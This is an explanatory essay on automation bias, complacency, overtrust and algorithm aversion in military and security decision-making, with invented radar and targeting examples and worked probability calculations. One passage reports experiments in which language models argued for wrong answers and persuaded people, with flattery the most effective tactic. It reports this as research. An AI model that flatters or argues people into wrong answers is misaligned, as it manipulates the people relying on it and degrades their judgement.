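# Human error, automation bias and overtrust in military and security decision-making

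## What do automation bias, complacency and overtrust mean?

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than its reliability warrants, instead of checking it oneself. Psychologists working with NASA described it in the 1990s while studying how people perform flight tasks with computerised aids. It matters to armed forces and security services because many of their decisions now start from a machine's output, such as a radar classification, a missile warning, a face match, a list of targets or a report drafted by a language model. People can trust such output too much or too little. Automation bias, complacency and overtrust describe different parts of the problem, though writers often use the terms interchangeably. An inquiry that confuses them may blame the wrong thing.

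An invented case can illustrate most of the definitions. Shortly after two in the morning, a sergeant is at a radar console in an air-defence battery when the software labels an approaching aircraft hostile. A second display shows the same aircraft climbing along a civil air route and transmitting an airliner's identification code. The sergeant has perhaps a minute to decide. She reports the aircraft as hostile, her officer orders a launch, and the missile destroys an airliner.

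### Human error before automation

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason sorts errors by what the person intended. In a slip or a lapse, the plan is sound but the action departs from it. The sergeant makes a slip if she means to select one track but clicks its neighbour, and a lapse if she means to warn the next battery but forgets. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong. For example, she might usually be right to treat a fast inbound aircraft that ignores radio calls as an attacker, but wrong to apply that rule to an airliner with a broken radio. A violation is a deliberate departure from the rules, such as skipping a compulsory call to civil air traffic control because the call always takes too long. The categories can overlap. Reason notes that failing to follow a standard procedure may be both an error and a violation.

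He also warns against judging the size of an error by the size of the harm. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, killing six people, on a route he normally drove in a single-decker. He had made an ordinary slip of habit, the kind that usually causes only mild embarrassment.

By Reason's scheme the sergeant made a mistake, since she did what she meant to do but her judgement was wrong. The scheme does not cover the source of that judgement. She took the conclusion that the aircraft was hostile from the software instead of reaching it herself. Skitka wrote in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that aids designers introduce to reduce human error may also create new kinds of error.

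### Omission and commission

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka set out the early work on automation bias in a 1996 book chapter, *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids: Made for Each Other?* Their research separated two errors. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice although contrary evidence was available, which is what the sergeant did. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose that on the following night a small drone crosses her radar picture without a label, and she lets it pass for want of one. (Reason uses "omission" more broadly, for any step that a person leaves out.)

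The word "because" in the second definition makes a causal claim that needs evidence, since tired people also miss things when they have no software. Skitka tested it with 80 students, who used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed a response. The aid failed to give a prompt for six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, each of which the other instruments contradicted. The students knew that those instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not, but they followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

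The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the group without it. An aid can be worth having even if it causes errors. The participants were undergraduates using a desktop simulation, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be in a trained crew, but the comparison does show that the aid made people miss things.

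### Belief, attention and action

Students who used the aid in that experiment later estimated its reliability at about 82 per cent on average, when it was actually 94 per cent. They underestimated the aid and still followed it when better instruments contradicted it. An inflated opinion of the aid can hardly explain that, so what people believe about an aid and what they do with it need separate terms.

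Overtrust is the belief that a system is more capable or reliable than it is. The sergeant would overtrust her software if she believed that it checked tracks against airline schedules and it did not. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the standard account. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with intentions, workload and time pressure affecting whether one leads to the other. Trust that exceeds what the system can do is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Calibrated trust matches a system's actual reliability in the conditions at hand. Conditions matter because a classifier might be excellent on fast jets at high altitude and poor on airliners climbing out of a nearby airport. An operator who trusts it equally in both cases shows what Lee and See call poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce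 only small differences in trust.

Trust is an attitude, so it predicts behaviour only loosely. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it because there is no other source of information. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed recent experiments on AI advice and concluded that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately.

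Complacency means paying too little attention to an automated system, by checking it less often than its risk of failure warrants. After some months of correct labels, the sergeant glances at the second display only once an hour, and this may do no harm for a long time. Checking rarely may even be sensible if the system almost never fails and a failure would do little harm. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. The two are still worth separating, because a person who does check can show automation bias by discounting the contrary evidence.

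Omission errors, commission errors and algorithm aversion are all actions or failures to act. Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is at least as good as the alternative. A corporal at the same battery shows it if he sees one false label, ignores every label from then on, and relies on his own eye, which is less accurate than the software. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the older terms "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for neglecting it. Lee and See give examples of both from outside the laboratory. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in, while paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army Research Laboratory,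 also started from the finding that operators both misuse and disuse automation. Parasuraman and Riley also used "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who still work with the machine. Abuse is not an operator's error, but it can lead to misuse and disuse.

Automation bias is a fault in how a person weighs evidence, and observers can only infer it from what the person does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term in nearly the same way, to mean over-relying on automated outputs and discounting contradictory information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University policy brief by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), also includes reduced vigilance and excessive trust. This broader definition is convenient for policy, but it gives one name to both wrong beliefs and lapses of attention, and better information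 might correct only the beliefs.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and base rates

How much trust is too much depends on how often the machine is wrong, and it can be wrong in two ways. A miss occurs when an attacker approaches and the software does not label it hostile. A false alarm is a warning or identification of a threat that is not there, like the label on the airliner. The machine is right when it labels a real attacker hostile, which is called a hit, and when it gives no warning and there is no threat.

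Engineers can make the software miss fewer attackers by letting it label tracks as hostile on weaker evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms. Reason says that designers in many fields tolerate false alarms because they think it is better to be safe than sorry, but that the same principle can lead to catastrophe in a military defence system.

The base rate is how common the thing being sought is before anyone considers a warning or a match, and it affects how likely a warning is to be right. If airliners outnumber attackers ten thousand to one, software that mislabels only one airliner in a hundred will still produce about a hundred false hostile labels for every real attacker. A sergeant who hears that the software is "99 per cent accurate" may think that 99 in 100 hostile labels are right, when nearly all of them would be wrong. In wartime, with civil flights grounded and raids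 every night, the same software's hostile labels could be far more likely to be right. Calibrated trust therefore depends on the situation as well as the machine. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to designers setting alarms without considering the base rate, which leads to so many false alarms that people stop using them.

### Who decides

The three types of system discussed most often in this field leave different amounts of the decision to a person. An alarm signals that something may need attention and leaves the rest to whoever hears it. A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. The sergeant's classifier is one, and so is a program that ranks faces or targets. An autonomous weapon, as defined in the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, is one that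 can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator once someone has switched it on (DefenseScoop, 2023). The 2012 version of the directive used "human operator" instead of "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The term is used more loosely outside the directive. According to an analysis published by Just Security in the summer of 2026, when a further update of the directive was pending, "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and people routinely confuse these weapons with semi-autonomous and operator-supervised systems.

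Supervision can mean that a person must approve each action before it takes place, known as having a human in the loop, or that the person can only veto actions the system will otherwise take. The US definition of autonomous weapons includes operator-supervised weapons of the second kind. If the sergeant hesitates, a launch that needs her approval does not happen, but a launch she can only veto goes ahead. The distinction between omission and commission errors fits the veto badly, because an operator who lets a wrong engagement run has done nothing, yet the fault lies in deferring to a wrong output, as in a commission error.

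Neither arrangement helps much against a shared error, a mistake that machine and reviewer both make because they rely on the same faulty source. If the second display used the same faulty database as the classifier, the sergeant could check diligently and still confirm the wrong answer.

### Why a wrong outcome does not prove bias

Even good advisers are sometimes wrong, so anyone who relies on one will sometimes make mistakes. The fact that the aircraft was an airliner therefore does not by itself show that the sergeant was biased.

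*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways of judging whether a person relied appropriately on a machine's advice. Under outcome grading, the person acted appropriately if they accepted advice that proved right or rejected advice that proved wrong. Under strategy grading, following the advice was appropriate if, given what the person could know beforehand, the machine was likely to do better than they were. In one of the paper's examples, two loan applications are identical in every feature and receive identical advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under outcome grading, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. In another example, a person who is right 60 per cent of the time is unsure of an answer and defers to a system that is right 99.999 per cent of the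 time. If the system happens to be wrong, outcome grading counts the decision to defer as inappropriate, although almost anyone would defend it.

Strategy grading is the better standard for judging people. Under it, a person is biased only if they relied on the automation more than the available evidence justified. The sergeant was biased because the second display gave her good reason to doubt the label while she still had time to act. Without that display, and if hostile labels in those conditions had nearly always been right, she would have made a terrible error without being biased. With the display, she would have been biased even if the aircraft had been a bomber using a stolen code, although her decision would have been right by luck.

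Experimenters still often grade reliance by outcome, which can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), "appropriate reliance" rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent as the researchers gave participants more detailed advice and explanations. The score rose because participants followed the advice more often and it was right in 75 per cent of trials, not because they had become better at telling good advice from bad. A participant who always followed the advice would have scored 75 per cent, higher than any of the four groups. A person who rejects everything can also score well if the test measures only whether people catch the machine's errors. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of catching errors must also test whether people leave correct output alone.

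Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a more exact definition. They look only at cases where the person's own answer and the machine's differ, and define the reliance level as the probability that the person then goes with the machine:

γ = Pr(final choice = machine's answer | machine's answer ≠ person's own answer)

Over-reliance means a γ higher than that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information and stakes. The stakes matter because a label may justify waking an officer but not firing a missile. Guo and colleagues then divide the loss from bad decisions into two parts. One comes from following the machine too often or too seldom overall, and the other from following it in the wrong cases. For example, two operators may each overrule ten labels in a hundred, but one may pick the ten false labels and the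 other ten true ones.

The method requires knowing what the person would have decided alone. Experimenters can ask before they show the advice, but nobody asks at a working air-defence console. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that no one can infer reliance when the person and the machine already agreed. If the sergeant had been expecting a raid and already took the track for a bomber when the label appeared, an inquiry could establish that she and the label were both wrong and still be unable to determine whether the label had changed her mind.

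## Why do people rely on machines too much or too little?

Checking a machine's output takes time and effort, and usually the check only confirms that the machine was right. Skipping it saves work immediately and seldom causes harm. Most explanations of overreliance start from this fact, but they differ on how much people choose to skip the check and how much their attention drifts. People also tend to stop using a machine after they see it fail, which is a separate cause of underreliance.

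### Effort and time

If people skip checks to save effort, a larger reward for checking should make them check more. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in conversations with language models, cites research in which people did overrely less when checking became more worthwhile.

Effort does not fully explain overreliance, however. Skitka also asked the 80 students in the simulated flight task how hard they had worked. Those with the aid missed far more of the events that it failed to flag, yet they reported as much effort as those without it and found the task equally difficult. They showed no sign of spare capacity either, since they were no better at keeping the symbol on its moving target.

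*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) appears to be a journal version of the same experiment. Its abstract reports that people without an aid outperformed people with one, but this holds only for the events the aid got wrong. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. That alarm is justified only if an aid's rare failures matter much more than its many successes, which may be true in a cockpit.

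A deadline limits how much an operator can check. An operator who needs 40 seconds to compare two displays and has a minute to decide can verify one track but not two. But the evidence on how pressure affects automation bias is mixed. Kahn and colleagues list time limits, workload and stress among the conditions that can worsen or reduce it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors. Participants made both omission and commission errors, but harder tasks and interruptions did not increase them, as the experimenters had expected they would. One possible reason is that people in a hurry can ignore the software's advice as well as fail to check it.

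### Attention and vigilance

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed that people who are able to catch a machine's failures may stop catching them when they have other work to do. Participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those whose system had constant reliability detected substantially fewer failures than the others. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied, so they missed failures because their attention was on other work, not because they lacked skill or information.

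*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, extends this explanation to automation bias. People have limited attention, and when manual work competes with an automated task, the automated task is the easiest to neglect because it seems to need no supervision. Even someone who looks at the raw data may show automation bias, because people can look at a gauge without taking in the reading. After an uneventful shift, the person is more likely to neglect the automated task on the next one, and this continues until they notice a failure. A false belief about the machine can contribute but is not necessary, which fits the students who underrated their aid and followed it anyway.

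Professionals make these errors too. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. When the pilots described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who thinks he has already seen confirmation has no reason to look for it. The false memories may have formed only after the decisions, so they are weak evidence of what the pilots thought they saw at the time, but they do give an inquiry good reason to distrust an operator's recollection.

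Experimenters have also found automation bias in some studies where people had only one task, so competition between tasks does not explain every case. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, drawing on an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, suggests that it also matters how hard the automation is to verify. Reading one gauge is easy, but checking a drug interaction means consulting references. In prescribing experiments, people whose software was wrong were less likely to open the relevant references than people with no software, and participants who spent less time on the references made more errors.

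Attention also fades when no other task competes for it. People who watch for rare events over a long, monotonous period detect fewer of them as time passes. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and have observed it in people who monitor semi-automated trains and industrial plants, and in people who watch computer networks for intrusions.

Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, let his attention drift while testing the company's Autopilot driving software. In a 2016 email that Kahn and colleagues quote, he admitted driving past exits because he "was immersed in emails or calls". Within weeks, another driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts.

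### Reliable machines and rare failures

According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a decision-support system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Reliability has this effect because a user who has seen a hundred correct outputs has learned to see checking as a waste of time and has had little practice in recognising errors.

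A more reliable system can still be safer overall. If it fails *f* times in a thousand outputs and its users catch a share *c* of the failures, the number that get through is

U = f × (1 − c)

Suppose one aid fails 50 times in a thousand uses and its wary users catch 80 per cent of the failures, so ten get through. A better aid fails only five times, but its users have relaxed and catch 10 per cent, so four or five get through. The better aid is safer, although each failure is much more likely to go uncaught. A smaller improvement could make matters worse. If failures fell to 25 and the catch rate dropped to 50 per cent, 12 or 13 would get through instead of ten.

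These invented figures show how a safety estimate can go wrong. If a planner measured the 80 per cent catch rate with the old aid and assumed it would hold for the better one, they would expect one failure to get through, but four or five would.

Users may also carry trust from one system to another. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system took that experience as their baseline for trusting other systems, some of which might be less capable.

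### Authority and divided responsibility

People may also defer to a machine because they regard it as an authority. Kahn and colleagues point to the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People who used the system accepted its figures despite substantial evidence of errors, and found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves than that the system was wrong. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who stop looking for confirming evidence once a system gives guidance. The effect is reportedly strongest when the system classes a case as normal, because nothing else is then likely to prompt a second look.

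People defer to a machine more easily if it seems to share the responsibility. Skitka's students rated how much the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. Those who gave higher ratings made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They answered after the session, so some may have been excusing errors they already suspected. The role of trust is less clear, because Skitka's table and text are inconsistent on whether students who thought the aid more reliable made more errors or fewer.

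Adding a second person may not reduce errors, because people often make less effort in groups, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka tested this with another 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and the rest in 48 pairs. Pairs did no better than individuals. On average, the students made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. In each pair, one student worked the controls while the other helped monitor the display and also solved multiplication problems. Giving the second monitor other work is realistic for a cockpit, but it makes the result a poor guide to how a reviewer with no other duties would perform.

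Feeling accountable may affect how people use automation more than being formally held accountable does. Mosier and colleagues experimentally varied the demands for accountability on pilots and found no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This may simply be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable, in which case instilling that feeling in careless pilots would achieve little.

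### Loss of skill

Someone who doubts a machine still has to be able to do the work without it. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues noted in the early 1990s that automation may harm a pilot's awareness of the system and ability to return to manual control. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes a similar danger in medicine, where people whose skills have weakened may be unprepared when a system hands control back to them. Both papers describe the risk without measuring it, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments on attention.

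It is still plausible that people who rely on a machine get less practice, lose skill, and then have more reason to rely on it. Unlike inattention, lost skill can't be corrected by looking harder. A reviewer who has lost the skill and follows the machine may not be biased, since the machine is now more likely to be right. The organisation made the mistake earlier, when it let the skill lapse while still counting on it as a safeguard.

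### Why trust collapses after visible errors

People who see a machine fail often then rely on it too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with almost 2,400 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used application data to forecast how well real business-school students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, some saw the results of 15 of their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Each then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay over ten more rounds.

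The model was more accurate in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90 to 97 per cent larger in a task about airline passenger numbers. Even so, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of the 741 participants across the five studies who saw both the human and the model forecasts, 610 saw the model do better. Even those 610 tended to choose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in one study the difference could have been due to chance.

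Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In all four studies that tested this, seeing the model's errors reduced participants' confidence in it, but seeing a person's larger errors reduced their confidence in the person in only one. Later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, suggests that people may also prefer human forecasts because they vary more, which gives them a higher chance of being exceptionally accurate. They also have a higher chance of being very bad, which makes this preference unwise when deciding whether to fire a missile.

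In the 2015 paper, participants who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in its forecasts than in human ones. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. It also notes that other writers have cited the 2015 paper as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general, when it is about how people react to seeing one err.

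The experiments on overreliance and on aversion are compatible because they tested people under different conditions. Dietvorst's participants learned the true result after each practice forecast, had no competing task and made one choice that covered all later rounds. Skitka's students had to decide event by event while operating a joystick, and following the aid was the quickest option.

### Alarms that people stop answering

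Everyone on duty can see when an alarm is false, and these errors accumulate. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley trace much of the disuse of automated systems to false alarms. They add that differences between people make it hard to predict who will use an automated system.

Ignoring an alarm that is usually false can be reasonable. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, it is worth responding when

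p × (cost of ignoring a real threat) > (1 − p) × (cost of responding to a false one)

If only 2 per cent of alarms are real, a response is worthwhile when ignoring a real threat would do more than 49 times as much harm as a needless response. Ignoring an air raid usually would, so the crew should respond to almost every alarm. But they learn from experience to ignore alarms, because someone who ignores every alarm is right 98 times in 100 and saves work each time. They also can't tell a real alarm from a false one by its sound.

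An operator can distrust a warning system's alarms and still rely on the system too much. Someone who has stopped responding to the alarms may still take silence as proof that nothing is there, and so make omission errors when the system misses something.

### Advice from language models

Older decision aids showed users a light, a label or a number. A language model can also give reasons and answer objections, which might help people spot bad advice or might persuade them to follow it.

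*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on the question in its title. In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how persuasive it was in the fifth.

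Across the experiments, participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust helpful models 67 per cent of the time and unhelpful ones 21 per cent. Without that feedback, a consistently wrong model still persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, and a good record gave a model no advantage. People relied heavily on the models from the start and relied on them less only when they saw evidence of error. In the fourth experiment, participants trusted the model's advice 83 per cent of the time and a human adviser's 65 per cent.

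It was reasonable to listen to an adviser because the questions were hard. Students in a trial run got 47 per cent right, which is no better than guessing. Without feedback, participants also had little way to discover that the adviser was bad. Given what they could know beforehand, many of them were misled rather than biased.

Advice given in a conversation persuaded people substantially more often than a bare statement of the answer, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants had been confident in their first answer. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that physicians in a randomised trial also showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when they used a language model, even when the model was wrong.

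Confident wording adds to the danger when it does not track accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) expresses the risk as a product:

overreliance risk = reliance on confidently worded answers × share of those answers that are wrong

Across the models in the study, the risk was highest in Japanese, at nearly 1.6 times the English level. An analyst who has learned how far to trust a model in one language may therefore misjudge it in another.

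People react to flaws they can see in the text. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants were less confident in their answers when the model was inconsistent. But when it was simply wrong, they were more confident than when it was right (average ratings of 5.10 and 4.82). They also asked fewer follow-up questions and spent about 63 seconds on each question instead of 71. They may have questioned the wrong answers less because those answers agreed with their intuitions.

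People can accept a machine's explanation instead of checking its answer. *Is That Clear?* cites findings that explanations lead people to accept recommendations whether they are right or wrong, while links to sources help people reject wrong answers. But few people inspect the evidence behind the links, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Opening a source takes effort, as reading a gauge did for the students in Skitka's experiment.

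People do not always check information they doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people working with a model into which researchers had inserted plausible falsehoods. The people who overrelied most copied whole paragraphs, skipped the initial reading and accepted false information despite hesitating over it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this effect persists even when the advice is wrong and people have a financial incentive to be accurate. This could be especially harmful in intelligence work, where "I don't know" is often the correct answer.

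The older findings still hold for machines that produce fluent text. Accepting advice still takes less effort than checking it, and people still need to see errors before they become wary. But a warning light leaves its user to work out why it came on, while a language model gives a reason with its answer, and a person can easily mistake reading that reason for checking the answer.

### From the laboratory to combat

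Most participants in these experiments were students or paid volunteers whose errors could not kill anyone. Fear and fatigue might make a soldier more or less careful than a student, and the civilian experiments cannot show which.

Some other differences have more predictable effects. Skitka's aid failed to flag six events in 100, because an experimenter needs enough failures to count within an hour or so. A military system may fail far less often, and its operators may watch it for months, so laboratory results probably understate complacency. But her students also had gauges that they knew were always accurate. A radar crew seldom has a second source that reliable, so some decisions that would clearly be commission errors in the laboratory would be defensible in combat.

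An enemy also has reason to cause failures, for instance by imitating whatever the software classes as harmless, and can time them for when the crew is tired or busy. Experimenters plant failures too, but without hostile intent.

Feedback may be the most important difference between combat and the experiments of Dietvorst and Jones. Participants could correct their view of the machine because they saw the right answer within minutes. A crew that relies on a machine's label to fire at a distant target may never learn what it hit, and will then have no reason to trust the next label less.

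## How much safety does a human check add?

A human check adds safety when the reviewer stops errors that the machine would have let through. That benefit can shrink quickly, even with a conscientious reviewer, as the worked examples below show. Their numbers are invented unless attributed to a named source.

### Errors caught and errors passed

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and an officer must approve each one before a strike. If she catches 60 per cent of the errors, 20 wrong targets get through. If she is hurried and catches 10 per cent, 45 get through. In both cases her superiors can truthfully say that a person approved every strike, but the check prevents 30 wrong strikes in the first case and only five in the second.

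It is hard to judge how much safety a review step adds without measuring its catch rate. The students in Skitka's flight simulation caught only about 35 per cent of their aid's wrong instructions. At that rate, about 33 of the 50 wrong targets would get through.

The catch rate also depends on how much of each item the reviewer examines. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this by having an AI model check short financial briefs, some containing one planted wrong figure. The model could look up a limited number of figures in the original company filings. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. People may catch errors at different rates, but they too can't find an error in a line they never compare with anything.

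### Shared errors

Now suppose that 40 of the 50 wrong targets come from an out-of-date database of addresses, and that the officer checks proposals against the same database. She will catch none of those 40, however careful she is. She still catches 60 per cent of the other ten, so four of them get through, making 44 in total. A hurried reviewer would let 49 through. The careful officer therefore prevents only five more wrong strikes than the hurried one, compared with 25 in the first example. Checking against a second source would prevent more wrong strikes than having a more diligent officer.

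Errors can also overlap when there is no faulty source, because some cases are hard for everyone. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out the consequences for software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays. If the software and the reader examine an image separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is

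Pr(both miss) = Pr(software misses) × Pr(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the two tend to miss the same cases, and zero when their misses are unrelated. If a radar classifier and an operator each miss 10 per cent of attackers, and their misses are unrelated, 1 per cent of attackers get past both. But if a fifth of attackers fly low, the classifier and the operator might each miss 40 per cent of the low ones and 2.5 per cent of the rest, which is still 10 per cent overall. Even if their misses are unrelated within each group, about 3.3 per cent of attackers then get past both. Multiplying the two average miss rates would understate that figure by a factor of more than three.

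Improving the machine may do little to improve the joint performance of human and machine. In an illustrative calculation by Strigini and colleagues, a reader and software together miss 18.9 per cent of cancers. Making the software ten times less likely to fail on the easy cases, which are nine-tenths of the total, lowers that figure only to 18.7 per cent, because readers catch nearly as many of those cancers when the software fails to mark them. The same improvement on the difficult tenth lowers it to 17.1 per cent. Even with perfect software, they would miss 16.6 per cent, because readers sometimes dismiss a cancer that the software has marked.

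Face recognition research has directly measured how hard it can be for people to catch the errors an algorithm leaves. An algorithm scores the similarity of two photographs and declares a match if the score passes a threshold, so a stricter threshold produces fewer false matches. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) gave 801 untrained volunteers false matches from four commercial algorithms at three levels of strictness and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The volunteers caught some false matches, but fewer at stricter settings, and their performance varied with the algorithm. They had not seen the algorithms' decisions, so deference cannot explain the decline. Faces similar enough to pass a strict threshold are apparently also harder for people to tell apart.

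The researchers chose the highest-scoring false matches at each level, so typical ones may be easier to catch. A strict threshold can also be worthwhile despite the weaker review, because going from one false match in 1,000 comparisons to one in a million removes 99.9 per cent of false matches before anyone looks.

Human and machine errors also overlap in forecasting. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared the errors of human forecasters with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The correlation was 0.96 on a set of questions about future events and 0.22 on a set about the results of social-science experiments. Much of the higher correlation may come from one large bias shared by the humans and GPT-5, because a simple statistical correction cut the humans' squared error on that set by about 70 per cent. Instructions meant to make GPT-5's errors differ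 from people's sometimes lowered the correlation and sometimes raised it, and made it negative in only one case. A negative correlation matters because, in the paper's mathematical model, it makes it much easier for a decision-maker who is unsure how good the machine is to be certain of gaining from it.

Few buyers of such systems would learn from accuracy figures whether the human and the AI tend to fail on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. Its authors say they know of no reporting standard for clinical AI that requires developers to measure this overlap.

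### More proposals, less time for each

Suppose the target software improves from 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and commanders respond by asking for 5,000 proposals instead of 1,000. The number of wrong proposals rises from 50 to 100. If the officer used to spend five minutes checking each proposal, she now has one minute for each in the same working time. If her catch rate falls from 60 to 10 per cent as a result, 90 wrong targets get through instead of 20.

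The error rate conceals this. Wrong strikes were 2 per cent of proposals before the change and are 1.8 per cent after it, so a report that gave only percentages would show a slight improvement. To keep the number at 20, the officer would have to catch 80 per cent of errors in a fifth of the time. (How far this resembles real target lists is a question for the later section on Gaza and Iran.)

Review can weaken while an institution still appears from outside to work normally. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on institutions that receive large numbers of AI-written applications, argues that reviewers with too much to read keep approving at the old pace by passing items in batches or judging them by signals such as the applicant's reputation.

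Errors also become harder to spot as software improves, because they become rarer (here one proposal in 50 instead of one in 20) and people are worse at spotting what they seldom see. In experiments reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), participants missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Pooling several people's judgements reduced misses in most conditions, but not in one where only 10 per cent of items were targets and individuals working alone missed more than half of them.

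Majority voting helps explain that result. If three independent reviewers each miss 60 per cent of errors, their majority vote will miss about 65 per cent. If any one of them can stop a strike, about 22 per cent of errors will get past all three, but the group will also stop more strikes on correct targets.

### Rare attacks and repeated alarms

A missile warning system faces a much lower base rate than a target reviewer does. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, is simplest in terms of odds:

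odds of attack after an alarm = odds before it × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Suppose the odds of an attack in any hour are one to a million. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the hours without one, which is about one false alarm every six weeks. An alarm multiplies the odds by 990, which raises the chance of an attack to only about 0.1 per cent. If a second, independent system with the same error rates also gives an alarm, the odds rise by another factor of 990 and the chance is about 49 per cent.

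That second step depends almost entirely on the two systems being independent. If both take their data from one faulty sensor, the second alarm adds no information and the chance stays at 0.1 per cent. If the second system would repeat the first one's false alarm half the time, the chance rises only to about 0.2 per cent. The starting odds matter as well. If a crisis made an attack a thousand times more likely, a single alarm would imply a chance of about 50 per cent. A later section covers how officers handled false alarms of this kind.

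*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example with the same structure. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. One flag implies a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, and two independent flags imply 83.1 per cent. People often treat a machine's agreement as independent when it is not, an error economists call correlation neglect. In the paper's model, the harm depends on how much of the machine's information the person already had. When that share is high, the person counts the same evidence twice, and advice from an informative machine can make their decisions worse.

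Whether to act on an alarm depends on the costs as well as the chance of an attack. The rule for answering alarms in the previous section can be rearranged to give the lowest probability at which action is worthwhile:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

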